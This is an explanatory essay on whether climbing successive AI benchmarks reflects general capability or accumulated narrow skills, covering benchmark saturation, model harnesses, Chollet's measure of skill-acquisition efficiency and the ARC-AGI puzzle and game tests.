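# Whether climbing successive benchmarks yields general capability or a string of narrow skills

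## What rising benchmark scores could mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Benchmarks cover school mathematics, graduate-level science, software repair, legal drafting and many other subjects. When the leading systems come close to the maximum score on one benchmark, people write a harder one and developers turn to that. Scores have risen steeply on one benchmark after another, and researchers disagree about what this means. The systems may be developing a general ability that appears in every test, or accumulating separate skills. Each gain may also make the next one easier.

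SWE-bench, a test of software repair from 2023, is a typical benchmark. Each task starts from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system receives the report and the project's code from before a human programmer fixed the problem, and it must write its own fix. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the two groups of tests that grade the fix. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. The others pass both before and after a correct fix, so they catch fixes that break something else. The system cannot see the tests, and it solves the task only if every test passes. Its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

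### How benchmarks saturate and give way to new ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, describes the relation between ability and score as an S-curve. Very weak systems all score no better than guessing, and very strong systems all score close to 100%. Differences in ability therefore show up in scores only in the middle of the curve, which new systems pass through quickly.

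A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number. They took the five best scores on each benchmark and asked whether the gap between the best ($s_1$) and the fifth best ($s_5$) was large compared with the uncertainty of the measurement. For a benchmark of $n$ tasks they estimated that uncertainty as

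$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

and defined a saturation index that runs from 0 to 1:

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right)$$

On a benchmark of 400 tasks where the best system scores 90% and the fifth best 88%, the index is 0.96. If the fifth best scores 70% instead, the index drops to about 0.07.

By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more. The exact count deserves little weight because it depends on how the index is calculated. Taking the square root of $n$ is a compromise, and when Akhtar and colleagues used $n$ itself, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although their ranking changed little. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five systems stuck together at 40% would count as saturating the test. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference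 to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept them private. Saturation can also reflect real ability. If a benchmark is valid, scores clustered near the top mean that the leading systems can do the task.

The successors of SWE-bench show how quickly benchmarks are now replaced. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, with 500 tasks that expert programmers had checked. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that reject correct fixes. Every leading model it tested could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, a sign that they had been in the training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.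 In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

Composite scores change their contents in the same way. The testing firm Artificial Analysis averages several benchmarks into one index, and the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows benchmarks being added and removed. AIME 2025, a mathematics exam for school students, joined the index in August 2025 and left in January 2026. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, left in September 2026, and Humanity's Last Exam left a month later. Saturation may not explain every such change. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU, an older test of general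 knowledge, and adds that a developer may leave a score out because of cost or positioning.

Developers also aim at these scores. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, advises teams to write tests that their system mostly fails, so that they have "a hill to climb". Once the system passes such a test reliably, the team keeps it as a check against backsliding and moves on to harder ones. Much of this improvement now comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks and the scoring program together form an environment. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), that people who want good results at a model's launch "take inspiration from the evals" when they choose which environments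 to build. Sutskever was partly relaying hearsay and offered this only as a possibility. Spending on environments is large. Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year.

### The model and the harness

An agent is a system that can carry out a task over many steps. Its benchmark score depends on its model and its harness, which developers improve in different ways. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and which usually stay fixed once people are using it. The harness consists of the prompts that instruct the model, the tools it can call, its memory, and the control code that feeds results back to it and determines when to stop. Improving the weights takes training data or environments and a great deal of computing power, while developers can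 improve the harness by editing text and code and rerunning the benchmark with the same weights.

A program can revise a model's harness, which includes its prompts, tools and workflows. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) describes automated methods that do this and score each candidate harness by how well a fixed model performs with it. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a method that changes the model's weights and the harness together.

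The same model can score quite differently depending on its harness. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro under a standard harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own, Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). In *Harness-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 66.5 and 73.1 across seven harnesses. The choice of model often matters more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Most of those figures come from single runs.

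Some score increases have little to do with skill. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. Among other faults, the grading code rejected the answer 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed the errors and used a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a significant rise in scores in February 2026, when Epoch upgraded its harness and the test environments, raised the limit on how much text a model could process, and retested key models.

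A model's weights and its harness also become fitted to each other. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, a model trained under one harness did worse when the researchers moved it to another with its weights frozen. They then trained it further under each harness with the same budget, and the harness that had first hurt the model produced the best agent. A drop in performance after switching harnesses can therefore be a poor guide to how well the model could do with the new harness after more training.

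### The deep world and the contingent world

Models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two pictures of why.

In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and the work that improves one does nothing for the others. Customers want models with many abilities, so developers do all of that work. AI has looked like each world at different times. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models, which learned only to predict the next piece of text on web pages, overtook specialised programs across a range of language tasks.

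Benchmark scores look much the same whether models have a single general ability (the "deep" world) or many separately trained skills (the "contingent" world). Suppose a company releases a model every six months and tests it on programming and contract law. Both scores could rise because the general ability improved, or because the company bought programming and legal exercises for every release. In either case, a statistical analysis will find one dimension that accounts for much of the variation, as Epoch AI's analysis did.

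The deep and contingent worlds would differ on a task that no developer had worked on. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that played no part in training and checking whether general scores predict the results on it. But outsiders do not know what the companies trained on, so they cannot tell which benchmarks are unusual. Heavy spending on training environments for particular industries looks like evidence for the contingent world, because a developer in the deep world would have less reason to pay for each industry separately. Epoch AI thinks this may be stronger evidence than its own statistics, but acknowledges that training in those environments might transfer very well to other tasks.

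In the contingent world, capabilities can still improve across the board, and Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle. But every percentage point on every benchmark requires investment, so progress continues only while the investment does.

### Transfer, coverage and compounding

The contrast between the two worlds runs together three questions that evidence can answer separately:

- **Transfer:** does training on some tasks improve performance on others?
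- **Coverage:** if it does not, can developers add enough separate skills to take in most useful work?
- **Compounding:** do earlier gains make later gains larger or cheaper?

In his conversation with Sutskever, Patel described two ways a developer could respond if a model is superhuman at programming contests but shows poor judgement in an ordinary software project. The developer can aim for coverage, by also building environments for ordinary projects and every other kind of programming that matters, or for transfer, by looking for a way of training in which practice in one environment improves performance in another. Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed, adding that the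 models resemble the first. The comparison is an intuition about the models of late 2025, not a measurement of them. It also leaves open whether a developer that can give a model 10,000 hours of practice in every subject needs one that learns as well from little practice as the second student.

An example with invented numbers shows what each answer implies. A system learns five kinds of task in turn: fixing software bugs, filling in spreadsheets, reviewing contracts, answering chemistry questions and booking travel. The sixth kind is planning deliveries for a warehouse. An untrained system scores 10% on any of them, and the developer wants 80%. Reaching that score on the first kind of task takes 100 units of expert time, data and computing.

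| What holds | Score on the sixth task before training on it | Cost of reaching 80% on it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither transfer nor compounding | 10% | 100 |
| Transfer only | 40% | 57 |
| Compounding only (each kind of task costs 20% less than the one before) | 10% | 33 |
| Both | 40% | 19 |

With neither transfer nor compounding, the developer has to rely on coverage. It spends another 100 units teaching the system to plan deliveries, and customers may not care that the five earlier skills didn't help. Whether coverage is enough depends on the work. If these six kinds of task make up 90% of what a firm needs, 600 units cover most of it. If the firm's work consists of thousands of rare kinds of task, the developer has to spend 100 units on each, and any task nobody anticipated stays at 10%.

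Transfer raises a system's score on a new task before any practice. The system then needs less practice in total because it has less far to go, but each percentage point still takes about 1.4 units of practice, as it did on the first task. Compounding reduces the practice needed for each point. For example, a system could start warehouse planning at 10%, with no head start, and learn it with a third of the practice the first task took.

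A drop in the effort needed to learn each new task is harder to interpret than a higher starting score. The system may have become better at learning, or its developers may have become better at building training environments, which would help them just as much with a different model. The later task may also be easier, as warehouse planning may be compared with fixing bugs. An experiment to test whether learning one task helps with the next therefore has to vary the order of the tasks and keep the developers' methods fixed.

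### Improving against a score

These distinctions matter for recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could improve AI systems, including themselves, at an accelerating pace. Some experimental agents rewrite their own harnesses, typically keeping the changes that raise their scores. Such an agent can improve only at what the score rewards, unless the gains transfer to other tasks. If it works on software repair and adds a step that reruns the tests after every edit, its repair score may rise while its contract reviews stay the same. A step that compares any finished work with the original request might help with both. Even then, the loop accelerates only if each improvement helps the agent find the next one faster. Programming is a special case because rewriting a harness is itself programming, so a gain there could directly help with the next rewrite. Epoch AI proposes to watch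 for such a loop by combining about 40 benchmarks into one measure of capability and looking for an acceleration. In simulated data, its method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. In the contingent world, however, the same acceleration could appear without a loop if developers began adding new skills to their models twice as fast.

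## The argument that benchmarks measure acquired skill, not the ability to learn

A benchmark score measures how well a system performs a task, but not what it took to reach that level. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance, so a high score is weak evidence that the system could handle a task nobody had prepared it for. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

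### Buying skill

A developer can raise a score without making the system better at learning, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. With an unlimited amount of either, the developer can reach any level of skill. For example, a programmer who knows every question on a test can write a table of the answers. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests Chollet designed, says this lets developers "buy" skill.

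Chollet's main example is chess. A person who plays well must have learned the game within a few years, using general abilities such as planning and memory. Strong play by a person is therefore evidence of those abilities, and researchers once expected the same to be true of machines. But Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on fast search through possible moves and on chess knowledge its builders had put in. Practice can also produce strong play without those wider abilities. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Chollet pointed out that players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release.

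In the 2024 debate *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Patel asked Chollet why a model that has seen everything should need to handle the unfamiliar. Chollet answered that the number of possible tasks is infinite and the world keeps changing, so even training on millions of tasks covers "zero percent of the total space". He argued that in a static environment, evolution could have encoded a fixed set of behaviours in human genes, as it did for many insects, but that humans evolved intelligence because their surroundings were too unpredictable.

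Chollet grades systems by how much novelty they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game does not generalise, because it never encounters anything new. Local generalisation covers new examples of a familiar task, such as labelling a new photograph after training on thousands of pictures of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. A robot that could enter any kitchen and make coffee would have this ability. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with those the system has encountered before, and humans are Chollet's clearest example. Chollet also asks whether a situation is new to the developers as well as to the system, since a system may handle an unfamiliar situation by following a rule that programmers wrote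 in anticipation of it.

None of this shows that high-scoring systems learn badly, since a fast learner would also do well on one benchmark after another. To tell a fast learner from a well-prepared system, one has to know how each was prepared as well as how it scored.

### The formal definition

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" and adjusts it for what the system started with, what it went through and how new the tasks were. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is

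$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

- **Scope** is the set of tasks $T$ over which the formula averages. Each task has a weight $\omega_T$ for how much it matters and a threshold $\theta_T$, the level of skill the system has to reach.
- **Curriculum** ($C$) is the sequence of situations and feedback through which the system learns a task. There may be many that bring it to the threshold, and each counts in proportion to its probability $p_C$.
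- **Priors** ($P_T$) are what the system already contains about the task before the curriculum begins.
- **Experience** ($E_{T,C}$) is the information about the task that the system receives during the curriculum. Irrelevant material, or material that repeats what the system already knows, counts for nothing.
- **Generalisation difficulty** ($GD_{T,C}$) is a number from 0 to 1 for how far the test goes beyond the training.

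Chollet expresses priors, experience and difficulty through algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Let $H(\text{Sol})$ be the length of the shortest program that solves the task to the required level. Let $H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{Train})$ be the length still to be written when the best solution to the training situations is already at hand. Then

$$GD = \frac{H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{Train})}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

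If a solution takes 100 lines and the training solution supplies 50 of them, the difficulty is 0.5. If the training solution is enough by itself, the difficulty and the measured intelligence are both close to 0, however well the system performs.

Suppose that systems A and B reach the same skill on one task with a difficulty of 0.5, and that both start with priors of 10. A needs 10 units of experience and B needs 990. (In the paper, priors and experience are fractions of the length of the solution, but whole numbers are easier to follow.) Leaving out the weights, the efficiencies are

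$$A: \frac{0.5}{10 + 10} = 0.025 \qquad\qquad B: \frac{0.5}{10 + 990} = 0.0005$$

A benchmark would give A and B the same score, although A is 50 times as efficient.

Now suppose that B gained 980 of its 990 units while its developers trained it for earlier benchmarks, and only the last 10 on the new task. Someone who watched only the final stage would think B learned as quickly as A. Under Chollet's definition, the earlier practice still lowers B's efficiency. It counts as experience if we measure from the start of training, and as part of B's priors if we measure from when B meets the new task. In the second case the priors rise to 990, but the total is still 1,000. The full definition also subtracts whatever the system contained at the start from the task's difficulty, which would lower B's efficiency further. Only practice relevant to the new task counts, so having learned unrelated things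 does not lower a model's efficiency.

The definition therefore treats transfer and compounding very differently, although both would help a firm that wants a system to plan its warehouse deliveries. In that earlier example, transfer alone gave the system a head start worth 43 units of practice, and it needed 57 more. The total is 100, the same as for a system with no head start, so Chollet's measure would rate it no higher. With compounding alone, the system had no head start and needed only 33 units, which would triple its efficiency, provided that the system had improved and not just its training environments.

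### Quantities nobody can compute

The formula cannot yield a number for a real system. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, notes that no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every possible result, or even approximate it to within a fixed error. The lengths also depend on the programming language. If the full solution has length 100 and the part missing after training has length 1, the difficulty is 0.01, which makes the task nearly trivial. In a language where every length is 1,000,000 greater, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost the maximum of 1.

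Gurevich grants that one could agree on a language in advance. The choice would still matter a great deal for tasks with short solutions, because the added constant can easily be longer than the solution itself. Chollet's own test puzzles have short solutions. In the debate with Patel, he called the solutions extremely simple programs when written in Python.

An older measure has the same problem. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) scores an agent on its performance in a large sample of simulated environments, weighted by their complexity. It suggests replacing algorithmic complexity with computable versions that also count a program's running time. A similar substitution might help with Chollet's formula, though the result would still depend on the choice of language.

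Gurevich concludes that the mathematics can inspire Chollet's approach but not serve as its foundation. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist whom Gurevich consulted, asked of Chollet's model, "what real world phenomenon does it correspond to?" These criticisms do not undermine the argument that benchmarks measure acquired skill, because that argument does not depend on a formula. But comparing how efficiently two real systems learn does require a measurable substitute, which may leave something out. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), for instance, equates learning efficiency with "action efficiency" in unfamiliar interactive environments, meaning how few actions a player needs. This count reflects the experience gained during the test but not what the player brought to it, so a model that had practised on thousands of similar environments might need very few actions.

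### A scale built around humans

Efficiency also depends on which tasks are in scope. Chollet limits the scope to the range of human abilities and argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the newest of Chollet's tests, defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that this gains precision but gives up a measure that would suit humans and machines equally. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, a profile that a single scale would describe poorly. The tests may also be much narrower than the human range. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026)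 points to the risk that they measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. A human-centred scope is reasonable enough for judging whether benchmark gains carry over to work that people want done. The tests' narrowness is a bigger problem, because a system could become efficient at learning puzzles without becoming efficient at learning a trade.

Chen also doubts that learning efficiency is what people mean by intelligence. Children learn more readily than adults in many respects, so on this definition people would become less intelligent as they grew up. This is a fair objection to calling learning efficiency "intelligence", but the argument about benchmark scores does not depend on that label.

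Chen also objects that the definition assumes a constant rate of learning, when one student may learn quickly up to 90% and then slow down, while another starts slowly but is faster from that point on. The formula avoids that assumption by counting all the experience a system needs to reach a stated threshold. But the student who looks more efficient at a threshold of 80% may look less efficient at 99%, so claims about efficiency need to include the skill level.

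### Evolution, pretraining and learning within a prompt

Humans do not start from nothing either, because their ancestors, as Patel pointed out, had billions of years of evolution in which to acquire a grasp of space and patterns. A language model's pretraining, in which it first learns from enormous amounts of text, would still count in the formula if one likened it to evolution and called both priors, because the denominator adds priors and experience together. The analogy makes the model look better only if one disregards both its pretraining and human evolution.

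Chollet argues that evolution left humans with very little knowledge of the world and a strong ability to learn. Psychologists call this inborn knowledge "core knowledge". According to Gurevich's summary, it includes a sense of objects, of agents that pursue goals, of number and of simple geometry. Chollet designed his puzzles to require only core knowledge, so that people and machines would begin on roughly equal terms. Pretraining gives a model far more knowledge, possibly including the solutions to many test questions.

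The boundary is hard to draw for adults, however. Patel observed that people spend years at school drilling algebra and geometry, and Chollet agreed that what they learn there is mostly memorisation. Adults bring all of that learning to a test, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how much it helps. Comparisons between humans and models therefore depend heavily on which prior learning one counts. Comparing two models with the same pretraining avoids much of this problem.

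A model can also learn from material in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. Patel's example was Gemini 1.5, a Google model that could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after it was given a dictionary and a grammar book. *PotARCin* (2026) accepts learning within a task as skill acquisition in Chollet's sense, where the demonstrations in a puzzle are the experience and the rule the model infers from them is the skill. Gemini needed little new experience to learn the language, but its earlier training in other languages would count among its priors, so whether it was efficient by Chollet's formula depends on how much that training contributed.

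Chollet replied that Gemini had probably found a suitable template in its vast training data and reused it. If pretraining really made models quick learners, Chollet said, they would do well on his puzzles, which even children could solve. Models have since nearly saturated the first version of the puzzles. According to The Decoder's report on a later talk, Chollet attributed the progress to methods that let a model adapt while it works on a problem. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), Chollet still held that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization" and called for new tests of how efficiently systems explore and acquire skills. The models' success on the puzzles doesn't undermine the distinction between skill and learning, but it does weaken Chollet's claim that they retrieve stored templates, which relied heavily on their earlier failure.

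### Measuring breadth instead

For many purposes it matters more what a system can do than how it learned to do it. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality, which they define as expected performance across tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is the score of model $M$ on task $t$, and $Q$ is the distribution the tasks come from. This measure does not rely on two assumptions that Dhar and colleagues find in much current testing: stability, the idea that a fixed set of tasks can represent a model's ability, and realism, the idea that a hidden property called intelligence produces the scores.

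They illustrate the point with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports, and it can play them all. The second settles on handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds that nothing of the kind can meet the sports' conflicting demands. But the successful robot practised polo and the failed one did not, so the example shows the value of training on every sport the robot will have to play. It doesn't show how the successful robot would do at a sport it hasn't practised, such as tennis, which is what Chollet would want to know.

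Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can mislead, since one model may fail only the hardest tasks and another only trivial ones. They therefore plot a model's success against task difficulty and define a second measure of generality as 1 divided by the spread of that curve. This measure is informative only for comparing models of similar capability. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond has a generality of about 3.5, while a model with the same cutoff at difficulty 10 has a generality of about 0.11, although it can do everything the weaker model can and more.

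They also overstate the mathematical case for broad testing. For $n$ tasks with $m$ questions each, they conclude that the error in estimating overall performance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nm}$. An earlier line of the derivation includes a term for the error from sampling only $n$ tasks, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ however many questions each task has, but they drop this term in the final step. For ten benchmarks of 10,000 questions each, and leaving constants aside, $1/\sqrt{nm}$ is about 0.003 and $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 0.32. Adding questions to the same ten benchmarks would therefore do little to help predict performance on an eleventh. Even the larger figure holds only if the ten were drawn at random, but people choose benchmarks deliberately and developers train for them.

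Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on Chollet's puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that a model ahead on one was not always ahead on the other. Success on the puzzles also did not translate into reliable results on practical tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. These findings are a good reason not to choose a model by its puzzle score. They are weaker evidence against Chollet's position, which concerns the learning of new tasks, because none of the comparisons measured how efficiently the models learned.

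Chollet came closest to answering the case for breadth in the debate with Patel, a year before *On the Measure of a Model*: "Generality is not specificity scaled up." However many skills a developer adds, some tasks will fall outside them, and only the ability to learn helps with those. Chollet conceded that memorisation could automate almost anything that stays the same, potentially including many jobs, and that this would be economically valuable. But Chollet expected it to fail in work that keeps changing, such as software development, and predicted in 2024 that there would be more software engineers in five years.

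Dhar and colleagues also expect tasks to change, and regard narrow systems as brittle for that reason. How much learning efficiency matters in practice therefore depends on how fast tasks change. A broad collection of skills is enough for a job if developers can build training for its tasks faster than the tasks change. Otherwise, the system has to learn the new tasks itself, from whatever experience the job provides.

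## The ARC-AGI tests of learning on unfamiliar puzzles

In 2019, Chollet released a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He designed them to limit how much memorised answers or large amounts of data could help, so each puzzle follows its own rule and gives only a few examples of it. If the design worked, a system could score well only by learning the rules from those examples. ARC-AGI has since become a succession of benchmarks itself, with AI systems coming close to the maximum on all three versions and ARC Prize preparing a fourth.

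### The puzzles and games

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. A puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and then a new grid that the solver has to change in the same way. In this simple example, G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is a black cell:

```
Before             After
. . . . . . .      . . . . . . .
. G G G . . .      . G G G . . .
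. G . G . G G      . G Y G . G G
. G G G . G .      . G G G . G .
. . . . . . .      . . . . . . .
```

The cell inside the closed loop turns yellow, and the open shape doesn't change. A solver who has worked out this rule can apply it to a new grid with bigger or oddly shaped loops. This requires understanding objects and the concepts of "inside" and "outside", which are part of the core knowledge Chollet wanted people and machines to share. It doesn't require language or facts about the world.

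ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules in one puzzle. In a harder version of the example, the fill colour might depend on the size of the loop, according to a key in one corner of the grid. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people take on average about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. ARC Prize tested the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that humans could solve all of them.

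ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to find out by experiment how they behave. The games contain no letters or numbers and avoid conventions such as green for "go". ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly work differently, so practice on the public ones should help little.

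Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people have solved each one, though a typical person would not solve them all.

The score for a level compares the number of actions the AI took, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed that level:

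$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. Because the ratio of human to AI actions is squared, a system can succeed often and still score low. One that finished every level of every game with three times the human number of actions would score 11%. Reasoning and tool use do not count as actions, however long they take.

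### How quickly each version fell

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in results that ARC Prize released in December 2026. The table shows these results beside the earlier ones.

| Version | First scores | Breakthrough | Latest results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% (winner of the 2020 contest) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024), at about $4,500 per puzzle | Slightly above o3's score by late 2025, at about $12 per puzzle |
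| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Low single digits | 84.6% (Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | 91.25% (Yi-Chia Chen's contest entry, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.1% to 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 81.2% with ARC Prize's standard harness (Claude Fable 5.2); 100% with a harness that uses the developer's own memory features (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

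Scores on ARC-AGI-3 barely rose at first. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra followed two months later.

### Better learning or more experience

These scores come from methods that give a system different amounts of knowledge and practice before it attempts a puzzle, so they are different kinds of evidence about learning.

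The winner of the 2020 contest used program search. Its developers wrote a library of simple operations on grids, and a computer tried combinations of them until one reproduced the examples. The system learned each rule from the puzzle alone, but it relied on knowledge that its developers had built into the library, much like the chess knowledge in Deep Blue. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a recent version of this approach that uses no neural networks and looks for the shortest accurate description of the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle.

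Training at test time brought the next advance, raising the best contest score on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5% in 2024. The system adjusts its weights while it works on the test, using the examples in the puzzles as training data. Some researchers have done this with no pretraining. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, on about a thousand puzzles with the test answers hidden. CompressARC, one of the contest entries that ARC Prize honoured in 2025, trains on a single puzzle at a time and solves between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1. These results are the best evidence of efficient learning in Chollet's sense, because all the data each network trained on can be counted, but they are far below the top scores.

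Other teams gave their systems more practice. NVIDIA's team won the 2025 contest with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per puzzle, by combining test-time training with hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles. Large developers can generate even more practice by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates that this loop could produce millions of puzzles. With that much practice, few of the hidden puzzles would be unfamiliar, even if none had leaked. This would be bought skill in Chollet's sense, because it would come from training on puzzles similar to those in the test.

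ARC Prize believes that this has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers. ARC Prize had given the model only grids of numbers, without mentioning the test or colours. The colour references are good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC puzzles or discussions of them. They are much weaker evidence that Gemini was trained on millions of similar puzzles, since the colour code has been public since 2019.

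Refinement loops get more out of the examples in a puzzle. A model writes a program for the rule, runs it on the examples, looks at the errors and revises the program. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents write and test programs separately, and another inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A refinement loop adds computation but no examples, so it makes a system more efficient under Chollet's definition. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, went further, writing in the contest's 2025 results that "refinement is intelligence" (ARC Prize, 2025). But the model in the loop still relies on its pretraining, and one of Frieder's selected ARC-AGI-2 submissions also used weights from further reinforcement learning.

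General reasoning training made the largest difference. Models such as o3 learn, mostly through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before they answer. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that answer without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of growth in their training data. This supports Chollet's claim that more pretraining would not be enough. The gain from reasoning training also suggests that skills transfer to unfamiliar puzzles, because developers train reasoning largely on mathematics and programming. The transfer is hard to measure for o3 because OpenAI trained it on most of the public practice puzzles.

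ARC Prize holds, however, that reasoning models do well only in subjects they already know enough about and where answers can be checked exactly during training, while human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the subject in this way. Grid puzzles meet both conditions, so success on them would not carry over to fields that fail either one.

### What the games added

ARC-AGI-3 blocks some of these routes. A player has to find its own evidence, and practice on the public games is a poor guide to the private ones. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, and the results did not carry over even to the other public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

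ARC Prize ignores scores on the public games, where a script that replays human moves gets 100%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and plan with it. The idea is sensible, but they also reran every game that scored below 80 with another model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the average.

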